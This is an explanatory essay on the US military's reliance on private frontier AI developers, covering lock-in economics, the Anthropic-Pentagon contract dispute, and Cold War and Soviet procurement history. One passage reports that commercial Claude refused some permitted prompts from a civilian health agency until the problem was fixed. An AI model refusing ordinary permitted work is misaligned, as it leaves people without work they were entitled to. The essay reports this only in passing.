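# Relying on private firms to build frontier AI for national security

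## What it means to rely on private firms for frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, analyse documents and images and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the United States, private companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and most of their customers are businesses and consumers. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) is another customer, though an unusual one. When its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with those four firms, it acknowledged that frontier AI companies lead the development of the most advanced models.

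The American armed forces have bought from private industry since the country's founding. Frontier AI is unusual because it would exist in nearly the same form even if the military had never asked for it.

A developer trains a model by running an enormous body of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips. At each step, the training software slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. When training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret and sell access. Some firms publish theirs, and anyone may download, run and modify these open-weight models. Even someone who has the weights cannot tell from them what a model will do in a new situation, so a careful buyer asks it test questions and grades the answers.

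### From a training run to a military user

Several firms usually stand between the training run and an analyst at a classified terminal, and each controls something different.

Chip makers, most prominently Nvidia, design the processors needed to train and run AI models. A chip maker has the most leverage over a military customer before the sale, when it decides who gets scarce chips and at what price. After the sale, the chips work even if the maker disapproves of the user.

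A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Oracle owns the data centres, rents out computing time and controls the machines that store the models' weights. These firms already run secure facilities for the government, so the Pentagon can place models inside existing systems instead of building new ones, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* points out.

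The model developer decides what the model is trained on, which requests it refuses, when a new version is released and what contract terms govern its use. Little of this power remains once the model is on a classified network. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. According to that evidence, Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (a firm that holds the main contract and hires other firms under it). The model then stays fixed, and Anthropic cannot see what military users ask it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement,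 which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

That holds only for the classified route. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene while it is happening. In 2025 this version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. So the developer's day-to-day control depends a good deal on the route by which an agency gets the model.

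The integrator comes last, connecting the model to the customer's data and procedures. The main example is Palantir, a data-analytics company. Its Maven Smart System is a command-and-control platform that includes language models and that the US military uses in targeting. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), taxpayers paid to develop the platform, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

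Several smaller firms also work in this layer. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) compares the model to a new warplane and these companies to the radios and runways it needs. Unstructured converts messy files into searchable form, Arize AI tests and monitors the finished system, and Ask Sage sells the interface where users type. Much of what they sell relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a walled-off library for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to the model along with the question. Whoever runs this layer therefore decides what the model sees. An analyst cleared only for Iraq has a library that contains nothing secret about China, and the model does not retain the documents it reads.

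Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS, and at one point Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers with models in classified work (DefenseScoop, 2026). An analyst who used Claude there relied on Anthropic for the model, AWS for the computers and Palantir for the software around it, as well as on whoever made the chips. One firm can also fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models.

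### How buying a fighter aircraft differs

An air force that wants a new fighter starts by specifying the range, payload and maximum radar signature it needs. Firms submit competing designs, and the state pays for most of the development and picks a winner. Only the state and allied governments it approves may buy the aircraft. If the air force needs stronger landing gear for rough runways, it adds that to the specification and pays for it, and commercial customers have no say in the decision.

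With a frontier model, by contrast, the developer decides what to build and raises the money before the Pentagon signs a contract. The Pentagon does pay to adapt these models, but civilian demand has already shaped their main features. Under the July 2025 contracts, the four firms agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic already offered a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security users.

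Private firms now even partly write the requirements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on records the outlet obtained by suing the government, shows that the firms also agreed to advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy and to forecast the risks of coming models. The Pentagon sensibly reasons that the developers know best what is coming, and it wants to avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that a company assessing the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest. Both points seem right because the seller has most of the knowledge a buyer would need to judge the product independently.

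The older arrangement had problems too. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton recalls that it brought cost overruns and slow innovation, and that the Pentagon could hardly leave a vendor once it had picked one. Even when a state writes the whole specification, it can end up with only one firm able to meet it.

Whether a state benefits from relying on private firms for frontier AI depends on three questions. The first is whether competition among firms gives a country a lasting advantage over its rivals, which for the United States now means mainly China. The second is whether the Cold War, when American companies competed with a Soviet state industry, shows that it does. The third is whether a government can get what defence needs from products that firms design for other customers, which depends partly on engineering and partly on bargaining power.

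### Lock-in and hold-up

Suppose the Pentagon has built its work around one firm's AI service, and a rival offers the same service for $100 million a year. Switching would also require a one-time expense of $80 million for security reviews, new software connections and retraining. The Pentagon would therefore pay $180 million in the first year if it switched, so the incumbent can charge up to that amount before switching would save money that year. This is lock-in, which means that changing supplier has become costly. Hold-up occurs if the incumbent exploits lock-in, after the deal has begun, to extract a higher price or better terms.

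The Pentagon would pay the $80 million switching cost only once, which limits how much the incumbent can overcharge a buyer that plans ahead. Tuck School of Business' *Lock-in* gives the general rule that the present value of all future overcharges can roughly equal the cost of switching. Over four years, ignoring interest, staying with the incumbent at $120 million a year costs $480 million, the same as switching and paying the rival $100 million a year. If the incumbent charges more than $120 million a year, the Pentagon should switch. A buyer that compares costs only within the current budget year will pay the incumbent $180 million, because switching would cost as much that year. It faces the same comparison the next year, so it pays $180 million again.

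Sellers can also foresee lock-in, and they may compete in advance for the customer. A firm might charge $20 million in the first year and $180 million in the second, the same total as two years at the ordinary price. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) accept that early bargains fully repay the buyer in the simplest models, but they think this usually works less well in practice. Early competition often fails to return all of the later profit to the buyer, and prices that begin low and end high mislead buyers about how much to buy and when to switch. They also cite the economist Oliver Williamson, who called the underlying change a "fundamental transformation". Many firms can bid for a contract, but the winner then acquires equipment and knowledge specific to the deal, so the losers can no longer compete on equal terms. It is uncertain how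 far this applies to the Pentagon, since the survey covers markets in general rather than a single huge buyer that can also regulate its suppliers.

Little of the $80 million would have to do with the model itself. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir describes installing a different model as simple. The rest of the work is slow, because staff have to take apart each connection to other software, the replacement has to pass security reviews, and users have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that in the meantime people will watch for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

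The Pentagon's own approval process caused a good part of its earlier lock-in to existing AI suppliers. Clearing a new supplier for secret networks used to take 18 months or longer. Newer entrants say the military cut this to under three months after it fell out with Anthropic, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

The state can also have the stronger bargaining position. In this example, a firm spends $300 million on a system that only the Pentagon can use, and running it costs $50 million a year. Once the firm has spent the $300 million, the Pentagon can offer $51 million a year, and the firm will do better to accept than to close the system down because it has no other buyer. The firm never recovers its investment. Any firm that foresees this will refuse to build unless the state pays for development first or guarantees its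 purchases, which is a large part of why states pay to develop fighter aircraft.

A frontier developer has a much stronger bargaining position because its model earns money from civilian customers whatever the Pentagon does. It can turn down a bad offer, and it has little reason to spend its own money on defence-specific requirements, which the military needs but civilian customers do not ask for.

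### Four kinds of dependence

Price may be the least important concern for a government locked in to a supplier. The government can also be forced to make other concessions, and it helps to consider four of them separately because a remedy for one may not address the others.

The most familiar kind of dependence is on continued supply. On a classified network, this dependence takes effect slowly, because the developer cannot switch off a model it has already delivered. But it can decline to provide the next one, and the field moves so fast that an ageing model soon becomes a handicap. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute. He worried that the one supplier might have fallen behind the frontier.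 The obvious way to reduce this dependence is to use more suppliers.

A government that uses a private supplier's model depends on the supplier's usage policy, a contractual list of what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these limits were purely contractual because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon was doing. The Pentagon now wants its AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for anything the law permits.

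A clause of that sort does not settle what the model will do, so the government still depends on the firm's choice of what to build. In February 2026, OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. But according to Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026), it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse a request that the contract allowed. The Pentagon has also tried to get models that refuse less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon says that the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording, so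 by its own account the Pentagon did ask for such models.

Developers are not responsible for every shortfall of this kind. One US official told Vincent that they needed only 20 minutes with Claude at home to do work that took four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or have the model work inside an email inbox there. DefenseScoop reported, however, that by May 2026 the Pentagon was saying its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. But limits like those the official described come from the platform, so a different model would not remove them.

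Finally, a government depends on the firm's choice of whom to serve. That choice can help the government. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But firms can also refuse military work. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, after thousands of its employees protested. The programme continued because another capable firm, Palantir, was willing to take over the work.

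## 1940s to 1960s: public money and competing firms in the United States

When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon was lucky that Palantir could take over. In the first two decades of the Cold War, the US government did more to have a second firm available. It paid rival companies to develop the same weapon, required suppliers to share designs with competitors, and used antitrust law to open up important patents. People who want Washington to work more closely with AI companies still point to this history. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, for example, cites wartime and Cold War partnerships to argue for an industry-led national AI consortium.

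### Who paid for research

In 1949, defence accounted for $762 million of the $940 million that the federal government spent on research and development, or about 81 percent, according to a historical budget table, *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. This is the best figure for the 1940s, but it covers only federal spending. The main national series, the National Science Foundation's *Trends in Federal and non-federal R&D expenditures*, begins in 1953 and also includes spending by companies, universities and others.

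| Share of all US research and development spending | 1953 | 1959 | 1964 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 53.9% | 65.4% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Defence (part of the federal share) | 48.0% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 33.4% |
| Space (part of the federal share) | 1.0% | 2.6% | 19.0% | 10.3% |
| Everyone else | 46.1% | 34.6% | 33.2% | 43.0% |

From 1953 to 1959, the federal government paid for an average of 60 percent of American research and development, including 51 percent for defence. In the 1960s, the average federal share rose to 64 percent while the average defence share fell to 40 percent, because the space programme grew quickly.

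Companies did most of this work. In 1953, they carried out $3.63 billion of the country's $5.16 billion of research and development, and the federal government funded $1.43 billion of their share, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D expenditures, by performing sector and source of funds*. The government's own laboratories did about $1 billion worth. Private firms therefore typically did research partly at public expense, whereas today's frontier developers raise most of their money from investors and customers.

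### Parallel projects

The best-known case of paying for competition is the intercontinental missile. Convair was already developing the Atlas when the Air Force hired Martin in 1955 to develop a second missile, the Titan, for the same job. The two designs were deliberately different. Atlas had steel tanks so thin that they needed internal pressure to keep their shape, and all its main engines were lit on the ground because engineers were unsure that a large engine would start at high altitude. Titan had a rigid body and a second stage that ignited in flight. The Air Force also used different subcontractors for the two missiles' major parts, such as the engines.

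Suppose each missile had a 30 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, developing two would cut the chance of ending up with no missile from 30 percent to 9 percent. If both relied on the same doubtful engine, the chance would stay much closer to 30 percent. The Air Force therefore got much of the benefit of funding both missiles from the differences between their designs.

Both missiles worked. Atlas entered service in 1959 and the first Titan in 1962, and the Air Force retired both in 1965 because it had better missiles by then. To insure against one missile failing, it had paid for a second development programme, which produced a missile that served about three years.

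The Air Force hired another firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering, and restricted it from making the missiles' hardware so that it would not profit from its own recommendations. By contrast, the AI developers that now advise the Pentagon on strategy also sell it models.

### Second sources, early purchases and open patents

The military protected its supply of electronic components more cheaply, by requiring a chip's maker to arrange a second source, another American firm that could produce an electronically and functionally identical part. Engineers often designed a weapon around one particular chip, so without a second source the whole weapon could be late if the chip's maker had production problems or left the business. The economist David Mowery writes in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) that the requirement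 also spread technology among competitors, because firms had to exchange designs and a good deal of knowledge about production to make identical parts.

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, finds that firms generally saw second sourcing as beneficial. A newcomer with a good product could reassure customers by having a large company make it too. It could also earn money as the second source for another firm's chip while it built a market for its own.

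A second source for a frontier model would be harder to arrange. A rival would need the model's weights, because training from scratch would not produce an identical model. The Pentagon can keep several firms' models on its networks, but these are substitutes rather than identical copies, and users would have to learn the faults of each.

The government also bought new components early. In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did, Slomovic reports. By 1953, when there was still little to buy, the Pentagon was funding pilot production lines at five companies for transistors, the tiny electronic switches that replaced vacuum tubes. In 1956, the Army Signal Corps committed $14 million to improve transistor production. It paid for all the engineering, while the twelve firms paid for equipment and factory space.

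Federal purchasing favoured different companies from federal research funding. In 1959, new semiconductor firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research and development contracts, but they made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Mowery concludes that procurement mattered at least as much as research money in shaping the industry. If the government had only funded research, most of its money would have gone to the older firms, which were losing the market. Western European defence ministries did something similar by giving most of their purchases, as well as their research money, to established suppliers.

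New firms also needed the right to use the technology. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, had invented the transistor in 1947. Two years later, the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit that threatened to break up AT&T, and the company became reluctant to charge high prices for patent licences or otherwise draw attention to its power. In 1951, it described the transistor to an audience including 139 people from industry and 121 from the military, and the armed forces paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The next year, firms that had paid a $25,000 licence fee could attend a second meeting, which covered how to manufacture transistors.

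The suit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T agreed to stay within telecommunications and licensed its semiconductor patents to any firm at nominal rates, asking for access to the firm's own patents in exchange. IBM settled a separate antitrust suit the same year and also had to license widely. The AT&T decree was only partly responsible for the spread of the transistor, since AT&T had already been sharing the technology for five years. But it had done so while facing an antitrust suit, and the decree meant that competitors could keep relying on the patents once the suit was over.

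### The first market for integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. The armed forces badly wanted such a device. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly because of vacuum tube problems. Transistors were more reliable, but a complicated machine still had thousands of separate parts, and the connections between them often failed.

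The military's own research programmes pursued other solutions. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, an automated method of assembling small circuits that worked but was obsolete by the time the project ended in 1953. The Army spent $26 million on tiny standard modules, mainly at RCA. The Air Force funded "molecular electronics", which aimed to make solid materials perform the functions of whole circuits without reproducing each component.

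Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working integrated circuit in 1958, without government funding. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild filed a patent for a version that suited mass production. It used Fairchild's planar process, a way of making transistors in the flat surface of a silicon wafer.

Private money paid for the invention of the integrated circuit, although the firms expected the government to be a customer. Texas Instruments knew how much the military wanted smaller electronics, and Mowery thinks the prospect of large contracts worked much like a prize. The company risked its own money because the military would probably buy a product that met its needs. After Kilby showed that the idea worked, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits for particular functions.

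Private customers were slower than the government to take a risk on integrated circuits. In 1960, IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, and it decided against using integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. In 1962, NASA announced that its prototype Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

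The Apollo computers used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962* entry on aerospace computers. The total, $4 million to $6 million, was at least as much as the whole American industry sold in 1962. By 1965, the Minuteman missile programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that the contractor for Minuteman's guidance system bought $16 million of integrated circuits that year. That was about a fifth of national sales.

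The table below uses sales figures that Slomovic reproduces from earlier studies and average prices from the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry. "Government" includes the armed forces, NASA and other civilian agencies. The government figures for the first three years are estimates.

| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Government share | Average price |
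|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government bought more chips every year, but its share of the market fell because other customers' purchases grew from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968.

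Prices fell largely because firms improved their production with experience. Many chips on early silicon wafers were defective, and as engineers fixed the causes, firms could sell more chips from each wafer. Tilton estimated that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the industry's cumulative output doubled.

The table allows a rough check, since dividing sales by average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. By the end of 1968, the industry had made around 3,000 times as many chips in total as it made in 1962, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. If the price fell by 23 percent with each doubling, a $50 chip would then cost about $2.40, very close to the actual average. Learning may not have caused the whole fall, since firms also cut prices to attract new customers. Fairchild cut the price of some chips from $25 to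 $5 in May 1964, and Electronics (1964) reported that these industrial versions matched the military ones except in the range of temperatures they could withstand.

The first government orders were for Apollo and Minuteman, but they also took the industry through the most expensive part of the learning curve. Civilian customers could then afford the product.

It is less certain how quickly those customers took over. A table in a draft of Mowery's chapter puts the government's share at 55 percent in 1965, compared with the 72 percent above, though both sources give the same total sales. Electronics World's survey of firms found an average military share of about 65 percent in 1964, while the figure used here for all government buyers is 85 percent. Civilian demand may therefore have arrived a year or two earlier than the figures above suggest, and the industry would then have depended on the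 government for an even shorter time.

### IBM and the SAGE air-defence system

Computers developed in a similar way, but the government paid for more of the early work. In the 1950s, the Air Force built SAGE, a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft so that commanders could direct interceptors against Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supervised the work, and IBM supplied more than 50 large computers. Mowery cites estimates that, from 1949 to 1959, federal money paid for 59 percent of the computer research and development at seven leading firms, including IBM, General Electric and AT&T.

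Expected government sales also influenced IBM's decision to begin full-scale development of the IBM 650, a machine it sold mainly to businesses. Before going ahead, IBM forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. It eventually sold 1,800, but when it made the decision, it expected the government to buy a fifth of the machines.

SAGE also trained programmers. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, took on most of the programming, and in 1956 it spun off the division responsible as the System Development Corporation. Air Force pay scales limited the salaries the new company could offer, and it encouraged turnover, partly because it saw training programmers as one of its jobs. Many of its programmers went on to work elsewhere in the young software industry. One SAGE veteran wrote in the early 1980s that a large data-processing project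 of the 1970s probably had at least one former SAGE programmer on it.

Other firms also received government money, but IBM came to dominate the commercial market. Mowery attributes part of its success to marketing and manufacturing skills from its long history in office equipment. Federal contracts helped IBM build advanced computers, but it had learned about business customers by selling them punched-card machines for decades.

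### Why weapons buying is not an ordinary market

Economists studied this system while it was at its height. The most influential work was Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), which came out of a three-year project at Harvard Business School. It used detailed histories of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial product developments.

On average, the weapons programmes cost about three times their original estimates to develop and took about a third longer than planned. Programmes with longer delays also tended to go further over budget. In a later review of the research, R. Bruce Williamson gives the correlation between delay and cost growth as 0.57, so differences in delay could statistically account for about a third of the variation in cost growth. All these figures are rough because they come from only twelve programmes.

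Peck and Scherer argued that an ordinary market for advanced weapons could not exist. In an ordinary market, a company develops a product with its own money, and customers decide whether the finished product is worth the price. A new missile is too expensive and uncertain for a firm to develop in the hope that its only possible customer will buy it. Nobody knows at the start how well it will work or what it will cost, and the enemy may make it obsolete before it is ready. The government therefore has to choose a contractor and start paying before there is a product to judge.

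Firms still competed, but mostly for the contract, when they could offer only a design and a cost estimate, so each had a reason to be optimistic. Once the government had chosen a firm, usually no other firm could finish the job. Under the cost-reimbursement contracts common at the time, the government also paid most of the extra expense when an estimate proved too low. This is the hold-up problem again, made harder because even an honest contractor could not have known the right price at the start.

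The large overruns make it hard to credit market discipline for the Cold War successes, since a commercial firm that regularly spent three times its budget would soon be in financial trouble. But they do not by themselves show that the system was wasteful. Estimates made before anyone knows how to build something tend to be too low, and officials who feared a Soviet lead often cared more about getting a weapon quickly than about its price.

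### How much public demand mattered

Scholars have disagreed for decades about how much credit the government deserves for the new technology. A 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Slomovic, held that firms and individuals developed nearly all the major semiconductor innovations without government research money, and that defence-funded research produced far fewer patents than commercial research. By contrast, the economist Vernon Ruttan argues in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that government played an important part in developing almost every general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use.

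The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. The MIT study looked at where inventions came from, and the history of the chip supports its view because none of the military's favoured research programmes produced it. Ruttan also counts development and procurement, where the record of Apollo and Minuteman supports him. Richard Levin, an economist whose work Slomovic draws on heavily, took a position in between, calling the contribution of public policy modest compared with its role in agriculture or aviation, but still of considerable significance.

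It is harder to say what would have happened to the chip without government orders. Texas Instruments saw its commercial potential from the beginning and built a small demonstration computer to show it. Civilian firms would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually. But IBM was unwilling to use them and early prices were around $50, so there was hardly anyone besides the government to buy the first few hundred thousand.

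Britain offers a partial test of whether early demand was decisive. G. W. A. Dummer, an engineer at its Royal Radar Establishment, described the idea of an integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. But Britain was retreating from missile and space programmes while the United States was expanding them, and it put a larger share of its research money into government and university laboratories. American firms ended up leading the industry. Early demand could explain this, but competition could explain it just as well, because the American military was also much more willing than Britain's to buy from new firms.

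The government also helped create this competition. Second-source rules and the antitrust decrees helped new firms enter, and Mowery points out that federal agencies competed with one another to fund research, with no coherent overall strategy. A single agency with one plan might well have put all its funding into Micromodules.

The market was therefore responsible for only part of this work. Texas Instruments and Fairchild took the risk of inventing the chip, and competition between firms drove its price down. The federal government took the risk of being the first large customer and set exacting specifications for early chips. With missiles, it carried nearly all the financial risk from the start. Soviet industry also had state money and demanding military customers, so the stronger argument for the American system is that it combined public money with firms that could fail.

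Even with public money and competing firms, breakthroughs did not come at a steady rate. Lofgren (2018), in *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation*, cites Scherer's later judgment that revolutions in weapons had clustered in the 1940s and 1950s, and that the programmes of the 1960s mostly dealt with small, stubborn problems left over from those revolutions. Federal research spending was near its peak share in those years. Some of the earlier success probably came from new science that happened to be ready for use, which a government cannot order from a contractor.

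The government's influence was also greatest when it was the main customer, and Mowery warns against assuming that the same policies will work in fields with many other buyers. The chip industry had many other buyers within a few years. Government agencies spent almost thirty times as much on integrated circuits in 1968 as in 1962, but by then other buyers accounted for nearly two-thirds of sales.

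## 1957 to 1991: the Soviet comparison and what it shows about markets

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and less than four years later it sent the first person into space. Many people in the West concluded that planned economies might beat market economies at developing new technology. The American economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States, and the Polish economist Oskar Lange thought computers could replace the market. But the Soviet Union fell badly behind in computers, and it collapsed in 1991, just as software was starting to speed up American productivity growth.

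Some people now use this history to predict who will win in AI. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which approach to a new technology will work, so it helps to have many firms trying different ones. Civilian customers buy from the firms that get it right, and that revenue pays for the next attempt. Planners tend to commit a whole country to one approach, and without rival firms they have nothing to compare it with. If this is why American companies out-innovated Soviet ministries, they should also out-innovate Chinese companies that answer to the Communist Party.

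The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) makes a careful version of this argument in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, where he writes that the next AI breakthroughs are "unlikely to emerge from centralized scale alone". Benson Pham's essay in the Hamiltonian Journal praises "the unmatched innovation of the private sector" and contrasts it with China, where Pham says the party coerces companies into cooperating. But neither expects markets to secure an American lead without help. Pham wants the government to guarantee purchases and take on some of the risk of building infrastructure, and Frey worries that a few large firms already control too much of American AI.

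### How the Soviet Union developed weapons

Nine ministries ran the Soviet arms industry, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Weapons Industry* (1986). One built aircraft, another built ships, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building made nuclear weapons. About 50 major design bureaus worked on 150 to 200 weapons at a time, and about 150 large plants assembled them. Between 1965 and 1986, they supplied the armed forces with more than 50,000 tanks, 50,000 aircraft and 270 submarines.

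Research institutes, design bureaus and factories were separate organisations with different incentives, even within one ministry. Relations between ministries were worse. Arthur Alexander recounts in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982) that Russians often said dealing with another ministry was harder than negotiating with a hostile country.

Designers also had trouble getting parts. Planners allocated supplies long before anyone needed them, and they set such optimistic targets that almost everything was in short supply. A designer who wanted a new component could not simply buy it, because the factory had no materials or time set aside to make it. Using a part already in production was safer, even if a new one would have worked better.

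The Military-Industrial Commission, which brought together the arms ministries, the Ministry of Defence and the state planners, existed partly to get around these problems. When it approved a new weapon, it issued a decision listing the participants, tasks, funding and deadlines. The decision was legally binding on all the participants. Arms factories also got the best raw materials, machinery and workers. Weapons purchases took up 7 to 8 percent of Soviet national output and about a third of everything the machine-building industry made.

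This produced simple weapons that reused old parts. An earlier RAND paper, *The Process of Soviet Weapons Design* (Alexander 1978), describes a comparison of a Soviet aircraft engine with an American one of about the same age and performance. The Soviet engine had about a tenth as many parts, cost about a third as much to make and needed a twelfth of the maintenance per hour of flight. American analysts considered it unusually good even by Soviet standards, but they saw the same approach in other engines. When a Soviet pilot landed a MiG-25 fighter in Japan in 1976, American analysts found that much of its electronics still used vacuum tubes. Its radar was out of date by American standards, but it was one of the most powerful they had ever seen in an aircraft, which made it hard to jam.

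Soviet designers also competed with each other. Time's *The Soviets* reported that the government might ask more than one bureau to develop the same weapon. The Sukhoi and MiG bureaus both made fighters, three other bureaus specialised in missiles, and the country ended up with six types of interceptor. For the MiG-21, the air force tried out 25 swept-wing and 25 delta-wing aircraft before choosing the delta. This was much like the American decision to fund both Atlas and Titan.

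Losing design bureaus, however, seldom disappeared, and their budgets and staff stayed about the same whether or not their latest aircraft went into production. Alexander thinks this helped in one way, since Soviet teams kept building and testing prototypes while American teams grew and shrank with their contracts. But it was also very hard for a new organisation to break into an established field. The Soviet Union had rival designers but no equivalent of Fairchild or Texas Instruments, the young firms that took the American chip market from older ones.

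Soviet arms ministries made many civilian goods. The aviation ministry produced vacuum cleaners and baby carriages, and the ammunition ministry made refrigerators and samovars. Civilian scientists also did several times as much military work in the early 1980s as in the 1960s. But little useful technology came from civilian customers. Soviet shops did not use computers to track stock, and the state bank, the largest in the world, had no modern computerised system for processing cheques, according to Time. In the United States, shops and banks were among the customers who paid for better computers.

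### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers designed respectable computers in the 1950s and early 1960s, but by 1967 the leadership knew that the country was falling further behind. According to declassified archives examined in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), officials considered three responses. The country could put everything into its own designs, buy the best foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences along with the documentation, equipment and software. The Ministry of the Radio Industry won the argument for using foreign technology, which it said would let it produce a modern range of computers that could all run the same programs.

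On 30 December 1967, the Council of Ministers issued a decree to expand the industry. The resulting Ryad family of computers followed the design of IBM's System/360, which had come out in the mid-1960s. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969. The choice of IBM's design does not seem to have been made at a single moment. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, notes that a senior Soviet scientific official had leaked the plan about ten years earlier, whereas the official history dated the decision to December 1969.

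There were good reasons to copy IBM. Its design worked, other Western manufacturers had already adapted it successfully, and a huge amount of software was available for it. But Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude in *How IBM Won* that the government put the interests of individual ministries first and ignored alternatives from leading scientists. The decree provided for 40 new plants and the reconstruction of 56 others, although many historians have blamed it for ending Soviet computer design. Ryad machines did later displace earlier Soviet models.

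The Ryad project was in trouble almost immediately. In 1971, Soviet industry beat its annual target for computing equipment by 14 percent, measured in roubles, but it built only 5 of the 20 planned machines of the first Ryad model, and the next model was not ready for its official tests. Factories had beaten the target mainly by shipping more parts to other plants in the same ministry and by building additional small computers. The first Ryad model also cost one and a half times as much as an older Soviet computer that could do more work. Six of the machines that customers received in 1972 stood idle because the ministry had delivered them without software.

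Software was the hardest part to copy. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) cites Western experts who judged that copying IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. The Soviet machines used different circuits, so IBM's lowest-level code was practically useless on them. Young programmers found the work tedious, and they could not learn how to test and integrate a large system by reading about it. The system commands were still in English, so some operators needed a dictionary beside them.

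The CIA estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a gap of about 15 years. The bloc's new computers also had to remain compatible with IBM's designs, and IBM was moving more of its operating system into proprietary code. The CIA expected this to lead to more spying on IBM.

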